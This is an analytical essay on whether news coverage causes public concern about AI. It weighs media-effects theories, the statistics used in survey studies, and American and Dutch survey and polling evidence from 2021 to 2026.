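# Does News Exposure Drive Public Fear of AI? The Evidence

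## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A newer question in media effects research, the study of how news and entertainment change what audiences believe and feel, is whether news coverage makes the public afraid of artificial intelligence (AI). Industry figures often make similar claims. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, a venture capitalist turned adviser to Donald Trump, called public distrust of AI manufactured. TechSpot quoted Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complaining that doom-laden messaging scares people away from investing in the technology. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* is closer to a claim about news itself, because it faults the media for focusing on the negative.

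The claim bundles three questions:

1. Do people who follow more AI news worry more?
2. If they do, does the news cause the worry?
3. Is the worry out of proportion to the evidence about AI?

People who blame the news usually want the answer to all three questions to be yes. But someone could accept that news causes worry and think this is good, because people who learn of a real danger should worry more.

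Researchers usually measure concern, the worry people report in surveys, rather than fear as an emotion. They compare concern with news exposure, which is how much AI news a person sees, hears or reads.

Fortune (2026) uses this comparison to argue against the industry. It argues that if poor messaging explained American pessimism about AI, pessimism would vary with media consumption, education or political affiliation, but that it instead appears across all these groups. This test is reasonable but incomplete, because if nearly everybody hears the same coverage, it could worry heavy and light news users equally.

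### How news could raise concern

Agenda-setting, the most modest of the main theories, holds that people learn from the news which subjects matter, whatever they go on to think about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 presidential campaign by asking undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The answers closely followed the previous month's coverage. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies. In most of the comparisons, the correlation between the media's ranking of issues and the public's was +0.50 or higher (+1 would be a perfect match).

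For AI, this means that more coverage should lead more people to name AI as an important issue, but not necessarily to think it more dangerous. McCombs adds that people also learn from the news which aspects of a subject to think about. If most AI stories were about lost jobs and few were about medicine, readers would come to see AI as mainly a question of jobs. He also notes that months of heavy coverage of the Clinton-Lewinsky scandal failed to persuade most Americans that it was relevant to how well the president was governing.

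Cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as television portrays it. Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) argued for this view in *Trends in network television drama*, and found violence in about 80% of the American programs they sampled between 1967 and 1979. In their surveys, heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to say they would be afraid to walk alone at night in their own neighborhood. Gerbner called this outlook the "mean world syndrome".

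Two refinements of the theory matter for AI. "Resonance" is the idea that television affects people most when it matches their own circumstances, as with viewers who live in high-crime areas. "Mainstreaming" is the idea that heavy viewing draws different groups toward a common outlook. Gerbner and colleagues found that heavy viewing was associated with more mistrust among white respondents and less among non-white respondents. If AI news worked like that, it could change many people's views without changing the average.

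Cultivation effects are also small. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) cites a pooled analysis of two decades of studies that found an overall correlation of 0.091, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

Moral panic theory comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who in 1972 described how a person, group or event comes to look like a threat to society's values. As the Open University summarizes his account, authority figures such as judges, police officers and politicians use the mass media to issue warnings and demand action. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) lists five marks of a panic: rising concern, hostility toward the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat, exaggeration of that threat, and a sudden eruption.

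Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, applies the idea to new technologies. Her cycle starts when people become worried about a new technology, often assuming that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to study it. The scientists have no theory from the previous technology to build on, so they start from scratch, and they work too slowly to guide policy. Then another technology arrives and the cycle repeats. One of her examples is a pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas.

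The history is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence about AI, because AI could be dangerous even if radio was not. Calling the concern a "panic" also assumes that it is excessive.

### Reading a gap between news users

Suppose researchers question 1,000 adults about AI and get the following (invented) result.

| | Concerned | Not concerned, or don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow AI news often | 400 | 100 | 500 |
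| Follow AI news rarely | 300 | 200 | 500 |

So 80% of the frequent followers are concerned, compared with 60% of the others. Published studies often report such a gap as an odds ratio. A group's odds here are the number of people who are concerned divided by the number who are not, which gives 400/100 = 4 for the frequent followers and 300/200 = 1.5 for the others. The odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

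The frequent followers are 1.33 times as likely to be concerned (80% against 60%). The odds ratio of 2.7 is easy to misread as "2.7 times as likely". Odds ratios make differences look larger when an answer is common, as concern about AI is.

When researchers measure news use on a scale, the ratio compounds with each step. With a ratio of 1.5 per step, a group that starts at 60% concerned would reach 69% one step up and 77% two steps up. A smaller sample widens the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data. The interval runs from 2.0 to 3.5 in the invented survey, but with 100 respondents and the same percentages it would run from 1.1 to 6.5. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

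### Five explanations for the same gap

The obvious explanation is that following the news made people more concerned. On this account, 60% of the frequent followers were concerned at the start, like everyone else, and the stories they read made another 100 of them concerned.

But the concern may have come first. In the table, 57% of the 700 concerned people follow AI news often, but only 33% of the other 300 do. This pattern would also appear if worried people sought out stories, which researchers call selection. McCombs gives a reason to expect it. People who find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it have a high "need for orientation", and in his figures 74% of them often used political news, compared with 54% of people with a low need. Their priorities also matched the news most closely, so selection and a real effect could easily occur together.

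A confounder, a third factor that affects both news use and concern, could produce the whole gap even if the news had no effect. Suppose 90% of older people and 50% of younger people are concerned about AI, whatever they read. If three quarters of the frequent followers are old and three quarters of the others are young, then 80% of the frequent followers and 60% of the others will be concerned.

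News could also lead people who had no opinion about AI to form one, usually a worried one, without making anyone's existing opinion more negative. Suppose that 125 of the 200 people in the table's bottom row answered "don't know" and that none of the frequent followers did. Among people with an opinion, 80% would then be concerned in both groups. Researchers can hide this pattern by counting "don't know" as "not concerned", as Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) did in their study of television news, *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*. McCombs reports a similar pattern for presidential candidates: the more coverage a candidate received, the fewer people chose the neutral midpoint when rating that candidate.

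The last possibility is that people misreport their news use. Perhaps all 1,000 respondents saw the same number of AI stories, but the worried ones remember them better and so are more likely to say "often". Forgetfulness unrelated to worry would instead tend to hide a real gap.

### What each kind of study can rule out

In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question each person once. They can control for a confounder such as age if they measured it, by comparing old people with old people and young with young. In the example above, the gap then disappears. Something similar happened to cultivation theory. Jamieson and Romer recount that heavy viewing stopped predicting fear in a Toronto survey once Doob and Macdonald controlled for neighborhood crime, and that Hughes and Hirsch reanalyzed Gerbner's surveys with demographic controls and found no remaining effect. Researchers can also separate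 out the "don't know" answers if they record them. But a cross-sectional survey can't show whether the news or the worry came first.

Researchers can compare the trend in coverage with the trend in a repeated poll, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. To do this for crime, Jamieson and Romer counted violent scenes in popular television dramas from 1972 to 2010 and compared the yearly changes with 25 years of Gallup polls on fear of walking alone at night. The population's age and income hardly change from one year to the next, so they can't explain a sudden rise in fear. The method also doesn't depend on people remembering what they watched.

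Its weakness is that other things happen in the same year. Jamieson and Romer could at least adjust for the official crime rate, but AI has no equivalent figure. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists wrote about it while the public tried it for themselves, so a rise in concern after that date could come from either the coverage or direct use.

Dubèl and colleagues combined a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, with a linkage analysis, which matches the news outlets each person uses to what those outlets published. They collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and ran a content analysis, a systematic coding of the text, using software to classify each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. For each respondent and each outlet, they multiplied three numbers: the days per week the person used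 the outlet, its number of ChatGPT articles in the four weeks before the survey, and the average tone of those articles on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who reads one paper five days a week, with 20 articles averaging −0.2, scores −20 for that paper. If the same person reads a second paper two days a week, with 10 articles averaging +0.1, that adds 2, for a total exposure of −18.

The researchers then tested whether exposure predicted a person's later opinion, controlling for their earlier one. This ensures that the coverage came before the answer, and it removes part of the selection problem because people who were negative from the start are not counted as having been made negative by the news. It also avoids relying on people's memory of AI stories, because respondents reported only which outlets they normally use. They could still get that wrong, and a regular reader of an outlet may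 skip every article about ChatGPT. Other changes in a person's life between surveys could also affect the result. Dubèl and colleagues describe the design as weaker than an experiment at identifying causes.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts. One group might read an alarming article about AI and another an article about gardening. Worried people, older people and news enthusiasts end up in both groups in about equal numbers, and the researchers know what everyone was given to read, so selection, confounders and bad memory can't explain the results. If the group given the alarming article reports more concern, the article caused the difference. Researchers still have to check whether the article merely led people who would have answered "don't know" to give an opinion.

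The harder problem is that reading a single article may not represent ordinary news exposure, in which people choose what to read, forget much of it and run into opposing views. Gerbner and colleagues doubted that the experimental idea of cause and effect fitted a steady flow of images and messages. If they were right, an experiment could find no effect even though years of coverage had one. An experiment could also find that an article raised concern ten minutes later, even if that concern was gone within a week.

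### Which worry, and is it excessive?

"Fear of AI" covers several worries. People may fear that AI will spread misinformation during an election, make daily life worse, take their job or end the human race (extinction concern). A person can worry about losing a job to AI without taking the risk of extinction seriously. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, from August 2026, gives job replacement as the main fear.

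A finding about one of these worries is therefore weak evidence about the others. Television reports on faked political calls could make viewers more concerned about elections without affecting their views on extinction. The worries may also start at different levels. If 80% of people are already concerned about something, news can't raise that share much, but a rarer worry could double. Some studies don't measure worry at all. Dubèl and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and someone could answer "better" and still be anxious about work.

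Even two questions about the same subject can give different results. Jamieson and Romer found that violence in television drama predicted how many people were afraid to walk alone at night but did not predict how many thought local crime was rising.

None of the four kinds of study can show whether concern is excessive, because that requires comparing the coverage with the evidence about the risk itself. Sensationalism here means coverage that presents a harm as more likely, more imminent or worse than the available evidence supports. Accurate information stays within that evidence but can still be frightening. Yan and colleagues recount that in January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A story reporting those calls is accurate even though it is alarming, but it would be sensationalist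 if it concluded from them that AI would decide the presidential election.

Quotations are harder to classify. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Paul Keary of the consultancy Teneo said that some AI executives say their warnings about the technology reflect genuine concern. A journalist who quotes such a warning word for word accurately reports what the executive said, but the warning itself may still go beyond the evidence. This is especially hard to check for warnings of extinction, because there is no record of past cases to compare them with.

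## Surveys that link individual news use to concern

The most direct evidence that people who follow AI news worry more comes from one American survey, *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*. In August 2023, Yan, Morrow, Yang and Wihbey hired the research firm Dynata to ask 1,000 adults how concerned they were that AI could spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. Respondents were judging a possible future problem, because the election was more than a year away and New Hampshire voters had not yet received the calls that faked President Biden's voice.

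Overall, 83.4% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned, including 44.6% who were very concerned and 38.8% who were somewhat concerned. Another 9.5% were not concerned at all, and 7.1% didn't know.

Respondents also reported how often they watched, read, heard or saw news about AI, on a seven-step scale from never to several times an hour. Each step up multiplied the odds of being concerned by 1.28 (95% interval 1.13 to 1.46). Yan and colleagues controlled for age, education, a background in science or technology, knowledge of ChatGPT and use of AI tools.

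This is a modest difference in percentages. If 83.4% of people are concerned, the odds of concern are 83.4/16.6, or about 5.02. Multiplying those odds by 1.28 gives 6.43, which is equivalent to 86.5%. So one step up in news exposure goes with about three more concerned people in every hundred. By the same arithmetic, about 71% of a group three steps below the average would still be concerned. Most people who rarely saw AI news were probably worried too, so news exposure can't account for most of the concern.

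### Television, age and AI tools

The researchers then replaced the frequency scale with questions about where people got their AI news. The 51.2% who got it from television had 1.47 times the odds of being concerned (1.03 to 2.11). An increase of that size would raise a group from 80% concerned to about 85%. No other source had a statistically significant link to concern, and the researchers highlight television in their summary.

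The results don't justify singling out television. The coefficient for print is 0.36 (an odds ratio of about 1.43), compared with 0.38 for television. The print coefficient isn't statistically significant because the estimate is less precise, probably because fewer people got AI news that way. To show that television differs from print, the researchers would have had to test the difference between them, and a difference of 0.02 is negligible. Both categories are also broader than their labels suggest, since respondents ticked a box for "TV and radio" and the print option included newspapers and magazines read online.

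Television users were older on average, so Yan and colleagues also compared people of similar ages.

| Age | Concerned, television users | Concerned, others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 87.8% | 78.7% | 9.0 |
| 25–34 | 81.4% | 80.3% | 1.1 |
| 35–44 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 4.2 |
| 45–54 | 86.3% | 77.5% | 8.8 |
| 55–64 | 90.3% | 87.1% | 3.2 |
| 65 and over | 90.9% | 74.2% | 16.7 |

Only the gap among people aged 65 and over was statistically significant (p = 0.015), and it is fragile. The sample had 108 people that old, and the percentages match 70 concerned people out of 77 television users and 23 out of 31 others. If those 31 had answered like the television users, about three of them would have been unconcerned instead of eight, so the finding depends on about five people. With six age groups to test, there was also roughly a 9% chance of getting at least one result this strong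 by luck.

The researchers suggest that the age pattern reflects generational differences in attitudes to technology and risk rather than television's direct influence. Those differences could explain why older people worry more than younger ones, but not why older television users worry more than other people their age. In the raw percentages, television users were more concerned in all six age groups, so age alone is unlikely to explain their greater concern.

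Using AI tools had no clear link with concern (odds ratio 1.04, interval 0.86 to 1.28). People who could name the latest version of ChatGPT seemed less concerned, with an odds ratio of 0.66, which would lower the share concerned from 83.4% to about 77%. But the interval ran from 0.40 to 1.05, so it's unclear from this survey whether knowledge reduces concern. The results may differ for other worries about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about a range of possible harms from AI, and found that experience with tools such as ChatGPT was one of the main correlates of concern.

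### What else could explain the American result

Awareness could account for much of the link. Yan and colleagues counted "don't know" as "not concerned", so 71 of the 166 people in their "not concerned" category had given no opinion. They defended this by citing research that such answers often come from people less engaged with a subject, but those people probably also follow less news about it.

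Among the 929 respondents who gave an opinion, 90% were concerned. If one more step of news exposure led 3.5 people in every 100 to switch from "don't know" to an opinion, and 90% of them were concerned too, concern would rise by about three points. That is the size of the reported link, and it would not require anyone who already had an opinion to become more worried. For this to explain the link across the whole scale, the "don't know" answers would have to come mostly from people who rarely see AI news. The researchers don't report a model that excludes those answers, but the data are public, so anyone could run one.

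They also merged the "somewhat" and "very" concerned responses, so their models can't show whether people who follow more news worry more intensely, which is where there was the most room for a difference.

The most serious omission is probably political interest. Someone who cares about politics is likely to follow more news of every kind, including AI news, and to worry more about an election. A survey by the American Press Institute gives this some support, finding that 81% of avid consumers of hard news hold politicians responsible for spreading misinformation, compared with 51% of people who consume little. Avid consumers were also more likely to blame every other group in the survey except local and national news. So people who follow the news closely may worry more about misinformation from any source.

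The published models also leave out political party. *In AI We Trust* (2025) found that the link between people's media diets and their trust in the organizations managing AI differs between liberals and conservatives. An average across both groups could hide that difference.

The sample was also unrepresentative. Dynata filled quotas instead of selecting people at random. Only 15% of respondents had a college degree, compared with 28% of American adults. People over 65, the group with the strongest television result, made up 10.8% of the sample but 19% of the adult population.

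Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they questioned people only once, that people misjudge their own media use and that there may be other confounders. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether television coverage of AI is negative. Yet they write in their summary that the concern was probably due in part to "sensationalized news coverage". Their survey can't support that claim, because they did not examine any coverage.

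### The Dutch panel

Dubèl and colleagues' linkage analysis of Dutch articles about ChatGPT let them test the amount and tone of coverage separately.

The researchers translated the sentences about ChatGPT into English and used software to classify their tone. To check the software, a human coder classified 100 of the sentences, and the two sets of classifications agreed fairly well (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so an article with two positive and five negative sentences out of ten would score −0.3. The researchers then weighted tone by the number of articles and by each person's use of 17 print and online outlets. To measure the amount of coverage alone, they left out tone.

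People exposed to more coverage were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. Among respondents who had not heard of it by the previous survey, the model predicts that 45% of those with exposure one standard deviation (a measure of spread) below the mean would learn of it, compared with 54% of those one standard deviation above. The model controls for education, social media use, optimism about technology and several other factors.

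The tone of coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, once the researchers controlled for earlier opinions. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to negative coverage, opinion shifted by −0.01 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.07. The largest shift within that interval is about 0.12 points on the survey's seven-point scale. A large short-term effect of tone is therefore unlikely, at least for these outlets, but a small effect could still build up over years.

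The average opinion of AI stayed between 3.3 and 3.6, slightly on the negative side of the midpoint of 4, and became a little more positive over the year once the researchers adjusted for earlier answers. The share of negative sentences in the coverage fell. Dubèl and colleagues also point out that, because there was no wave of alarm during the study, they could not test what effect the media have during a panic.

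Several other limits matter here:

- The researchers coded newspapers and news websites but no television. They did ask how often people watched television news, and people who watched more had slightly more positive views of ChatGPT. This is the opposite of what the American survey would suggest, although the two studies asked about different things.
- They studied only ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to AI-generated fakes, job losses or extinction concern.
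- They asked about outlet use once, at the start, and a person's habits may have changed.
- Many people dropped out. The panel began with 2,216 respondents, 1,128 took part in the last survey, and 750 of those remained after quality checks and other exclusions. If the people who left were easier to influence, the study would understate the effect of news.

People who read many newspapers see more positive and more negative articles than other people do, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

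### How both studies can be right

The American researchers found that people who follow more AI news are more concerned, and the Dutch researchers found that the tone of news did not change opinions. These results are compatible because someone could think that ChatGPT will improve society and still expect faked recordings during an election campaign.

News could also raise concern by informing people, whatever its tone. The Dutch panel suggests that people learn from coverage about a technology they had not heard of. In the American survey, nine in ten people with an opinion about AI and election misinformation were concerned. A dry report that software can now imitate a candidate's voice might therefore move someone from "don't know" to "somewhat concerned". If so, calmer wording would have made little difference, and only less coverage would have kept concern down.

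Another possibility is that news had no effect on concern in either country. Political interest or selection could have produced the American link, and the Dutch design removes part of the selection problem. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need a panel study in which they ask about a specific harm, record "don't know" answers separately and code television as well as newspapers.

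### Technology news before ChatGPT

An earlier American panel survey suggests that people who follow the news are more supportive of AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked about news on technology in general, and measured support for AI with questions about its development, public funding and a possible ban.

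People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI between the two surveys. Support was about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale among people who followed it nearly every day than among those who followed it less than a few times a month, after controls for earlier support, party, ideology and other factors. The researchers attribute this to mostly favorable coverage. Of 114 news stories from that period, 55% presented AI as a source of social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, meaning a danger that people can't contain once they release it. Alternatively, technology enthusiasts may both follow technology news and warm to AI faster. The controls included how much people relied on technology, but not how much they liked it.

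Brewer and colleagues also asked respondents what first came to mind about AI. Each step up in following technology news multiplied the odds of mentioning progress by 1.27 and the odds of mentioning a Pandora's box danger by 1.34. So the people who became more supportive were also more likely to think of dangers, perhaps because they had read more arguments on both sides.

This is also the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring concern about extinction. AI taking over or ending the world was the most common Pandora's box answer, but only 56 of the 1,936 respondents gave it. The researchers did not test whether technology news predicted that answer in particular.

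### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys don't show that news users are generally more negative. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked a national panel about media use in March 2023 and about AI scientists in February 2024 and February 2025, including whether these scientists are trustworthy and whether their work has unintended consequences. People who used centrist news or social media more had slightly more favorable views in both years, after controlling for ideology. Fox News use was linked to slightly less favorable views in 2024 but had no clear link in 2025.

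None of these links was strong. Media use and ideology together accounted for about 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 38% for scientists in general. In *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, Li, Zheng and Xu (2025) likewise ranked media use behind trust and ways of coping with a perceived threat, but ahead of knowledge, in explaining 981 American adults' opinions about AI.

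Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Among people who paid attention to media, especially to stories about the political or ethical implications of new technologies, 60.3% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 52% of all respondents. The researchers write that attention "increased" support, but a cross-sectional survey can't show that. Education might explain the difference, since support among college graduates was similar, at 60.7%. Someone could also support research because they think AI is risky. Nearly half of the respondents (48.6%) thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but the researchers didn't break that answer down by news use, only by party, age, education, gender and attitude to science.

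The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* also doesn't show whether people who had heard more about AI were more pessimistic. It reports on a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, in which 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In the same survey, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 17% who expected a positive effect. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, concluded that Americans are paying attention to AI and that "what they see concerns them". But the center's detailed results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), split these answers only by party, whereas Pew Research Center compares people by how much they have heard.

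Even the split by party shows why the analysis should account for party. Among Democrats, 81% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 47% expected it to have a negative impact. Among Republicans, the figures were 76% and 35%. Pooling the two parties could show that people who had heard more were more pessimistic, even if hearing about AI had not changed anyone's expectations.

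## News coverage and opinion polls, 2021 to 2026

If news coverage makes people worry about AI, concern should have jumped in 2023, when AI became a major news story. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for developers to pause work on some large AI systems for at least six months. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google and began warning publicly about AI. At the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

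In mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By early August 2023 the share had risen to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys, so the timing is consistent with the theory that news raises concern, but it is equally consistent with the arrival of ChatGPT itself having raised it.

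*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's full series for the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
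| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

New wording didn't cause the jump. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that only the 2021 question differed, by also explaining what AI programs do.

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of adults who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who felt more excited fell from 15% to 10%. Many of the adults behind the 14-point rise in "more concerned" answers had therefore probably been somewhat concerned already.

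### Hearing more about AI does not explain the rise

Pew also asked people how much they had heard about AI, and the share who said "a lot" rose from 26% to 33% between the two surveys. This is only a rough measure of how much coverage reached people, since they may also have heard about AI from friends or at work. It is still useful because Pew reported concern separately for people who had heard a lot and those who had heard a little.

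| Heard about AI | More concerned, December 2022 | More concerned, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 39% | 58% |

In both surveys, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard a little. If 7 people in every 100 had moved from "a little" to "a lot" and each group had kept its December level of concern, overall concern would have fallen by about half a point (7% of the 8-point gap). Instead it rose by 14 points, because concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. Some people must also have moved out of the group that had heard nothing, but that group was too small to change the result much.

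So growing awareness can't explain the rise by itself, but a change in the content of the news still could. Someone who had heard "a lot" in December might have been reading about students using ChatGPT for homework, and by August about scientists who feared extinction. That person would give Pew the same answer both times. Personal use could also explain the rise, since people in both groups had eight months to try the new tools.

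The pattern is also the opposite of the one in the American television study, where people who followed more AI news were more concerned about election misinformation. One reason may be that excitement can offset concern in answers to Pew's question, so the results may not show the worries of AI enthusiasts.

### Extinction concern rose and fell on a different schedule

On April 3, 2023, shortly after the pause letter, the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. It has repeated the question several times.

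| Poll | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| YouGov, earlier 2024 poll | 15% | 39% |
| YouGov, late 2024 | not available | 36% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 14% | 37% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 16% | 43% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | 18% | 45% |

Most of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points. Sampling error could therefore explain a change of two or three points, but not the fall from 46% to 36% or the recovery to 45%.

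The series starts after the pause letter, so it can't show whether coverage of the letter raised concern about extinction. It does cover May, when Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement made news. By November, concern was no higher than in April, and the share who were not at all concerned had grown from 17% to 23%. If stories about extinction had a large and lasting effect on this concern, it should have been higher in November.

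The April result might have been too high for another reason, since the question before it quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov checked this a few days later with a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens. This time the letter came after the extinction question, and respondents could first say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

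In the same poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to different descriptions of the proposed pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics. With only about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The earlier poll found 69% support using the same wording as the 61% group. The letter may have had more influence when it was new, but the two polls also differed in question order and in who took part.

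People who say they know a lot about AI are more concerned about extinction, whereas Pew found the opposite for concern about AI in daily life. In a late 2024 poll of 1,110 adults (Nanji, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. In the April 2023 repeat, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

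Age could explain some of this. In that poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also more concerned about human extinction in general (62% against 29%), which the pollsters asked about before mentioning any cause. If young people also use AI more, frequent users will look more worried about extinction even if using AI doesn't affect how worried they are.

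### What people mean when they say they are concerned

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, pointed out that "how concerned are you?" is ambiguous when asked about extinction. Someone could answer "very" because they think extinction is likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because they often worry about it. So in April 2023 the organization surveyed 2,444 adults and asked about likelihood and worry separately. An estimated 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

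Other wordings give much higher numbers. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* reports an August 2023 YouGov poll of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans agreed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. People can agree with that statement while worrying very little about AI.

The same problem affects questions about harm in general. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm. In January 2023, before the pause letter, Monmouth University had found that 9% expected more good and 41% expected more harm. Opinion is unlikely to have become that much more positive while Pew's measure of concern was rising. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" may have made people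 think of something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options between good and harm than Monmouth did.

Worry about extinction also has little effect on people's political priorities. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. This counts against the view that the news has caused a panic. If agenda-setting had worked for AI, many more voters should have named it after more than three years of coverage. The limit of two issues makes this a hard test, however, since AI has to compete with concerns like the cost of living.

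### After 2023, the polls disagree

Pew's overall figure hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, though people kept hearing about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. If each additional story made people more worried, Pew's figure should have kept climbing. But it could have levelled off because news coverage had already worried most of the people it could in 2023 and then kept them worried.

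Overall concern leveled off partly because opposite changes in two age groups roughly canceled out. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

Television is unlikely to explain the rise in concern among young people, because its audience is older. If television were driving the recent growth in concern, that growth should have been strongest among older adults, but concern among people aged 65 and over was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2023. Young people may be getting alarming stories elsewhere, such as on social media, but Pew's question doesn't measure that.

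Gallup's trend looks different from Pew's. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, with the largest increase between 2025 and 2026.

YouGov recorded an earlier change. The share of its respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was still 46% in spring 2026. One pollster therefore recorded a sharp turn against AI in the first half of 2025, another recorded its most favorable result that year, and a third recorded almost no change. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare. Because the pollsters disagree about when opinion changed, someone who wants to link the change to a wave of coverage can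 probably find a poll that fits.

A full test would also need a monthly count of American news stories about AI, with each story coded for tone. The closest equivalent is the Dutch panel's collection of articles about ChatGPT. If American coverage also became less negative during 2023, the rise in concern that year would be easier to attribute to the amount of news than to its tone.

### Jobs, personal use and politics

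Fear of losing jobs to AI is the most obvious rival explanation for the recent rise in fear of AI among young people. McClain and Park report that in 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose only from 58% to 63%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share among adults of all ages rose even more, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

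But job fears could still come from the news, because people have to learn about job losses from somewhere. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 74% of respondents said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and only 2% said it had happened to them. Among workers, 36% were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 35% in July 2023. So people became gloomier about the country while their worry about themselves stayed level. This roughly fits the idea that the gloom came from news, social media or company announcements rather than direct experience. But someone could also reach the same conclusion without reading any news, by trying a chatbot and seeing how well it does office work.

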